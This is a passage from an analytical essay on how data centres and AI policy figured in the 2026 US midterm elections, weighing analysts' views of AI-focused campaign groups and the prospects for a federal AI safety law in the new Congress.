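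Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes the opposite case, citing the local votes and the exit polls. It also argues that data centres were partly a cost-of-living issue, so polls that rank the two issues separately understate the importance of data centres. But it acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Texas fits this explanation, because Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing permits, then lost to a Democrat who wanted a moratorium. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more likely to try the message. Randomly assigning advertisements to voters would settle whether the message itself lost votes,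 but no campaign seems to have published such a test.

The groups that did campaign openly on AI have an excellent record, but it doesn't prove much. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attacked candidates over AI and the industry's money, and all 11 of their targets lost. Those targets were ten people, since both groups opposed Husted. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the national swing.

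The other networks' results suggest that party mattered more than AI policy. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, although supporters of safety rules backed both groups. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First. If voters had been choosing candidates for their positions on AI safety, more of Public First's Republicans would probably have won. But few voters probably knew which network supported which candidate, because the advertisements said so little about AI.

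Most analysts think AI played a secondary part in the midterms. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that it didn't decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, and Lundry calls the midterms an "affordability election". But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to the party's use of voters' anxiety about technology. These views are compatible if AI made people somewhat angrier about bills, jobs and corruption, which they would have voted on anyway.

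### From votes to safety law

The election has already produced local laws on data centres, though some of the measures were only advisory. No federal law on AI safety has come from it yet, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill within months, with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Mesa reported that Democrats had won at least 54 seats and could still win two more, so they would need four to six Republicans even if every Democrat voted for the bill. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) doubt that Democrats will agree, because very different kinds of Democrat won and the party has little consensus on AI.

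Politicians may act on their own reading of the election even if few voters had AI in mind. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed limits on AI in the midterms. Trahan is a Democratic member of Congress and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, one of the main federal AI bills, so this is partly advocacy. But legislators who believe it will be more eager to regulate, and Hashim thinks Leading the Future's defeats will make them less afraid of the industry's money. So voters angry about prices and Trump could bring about an AI safety law even though hardly any of them considered it their top priority.

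Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override a veto. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) reported that he defended the data-centre industry during the campaign. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat could change his mind, but admits that nothing is certain with Trump.
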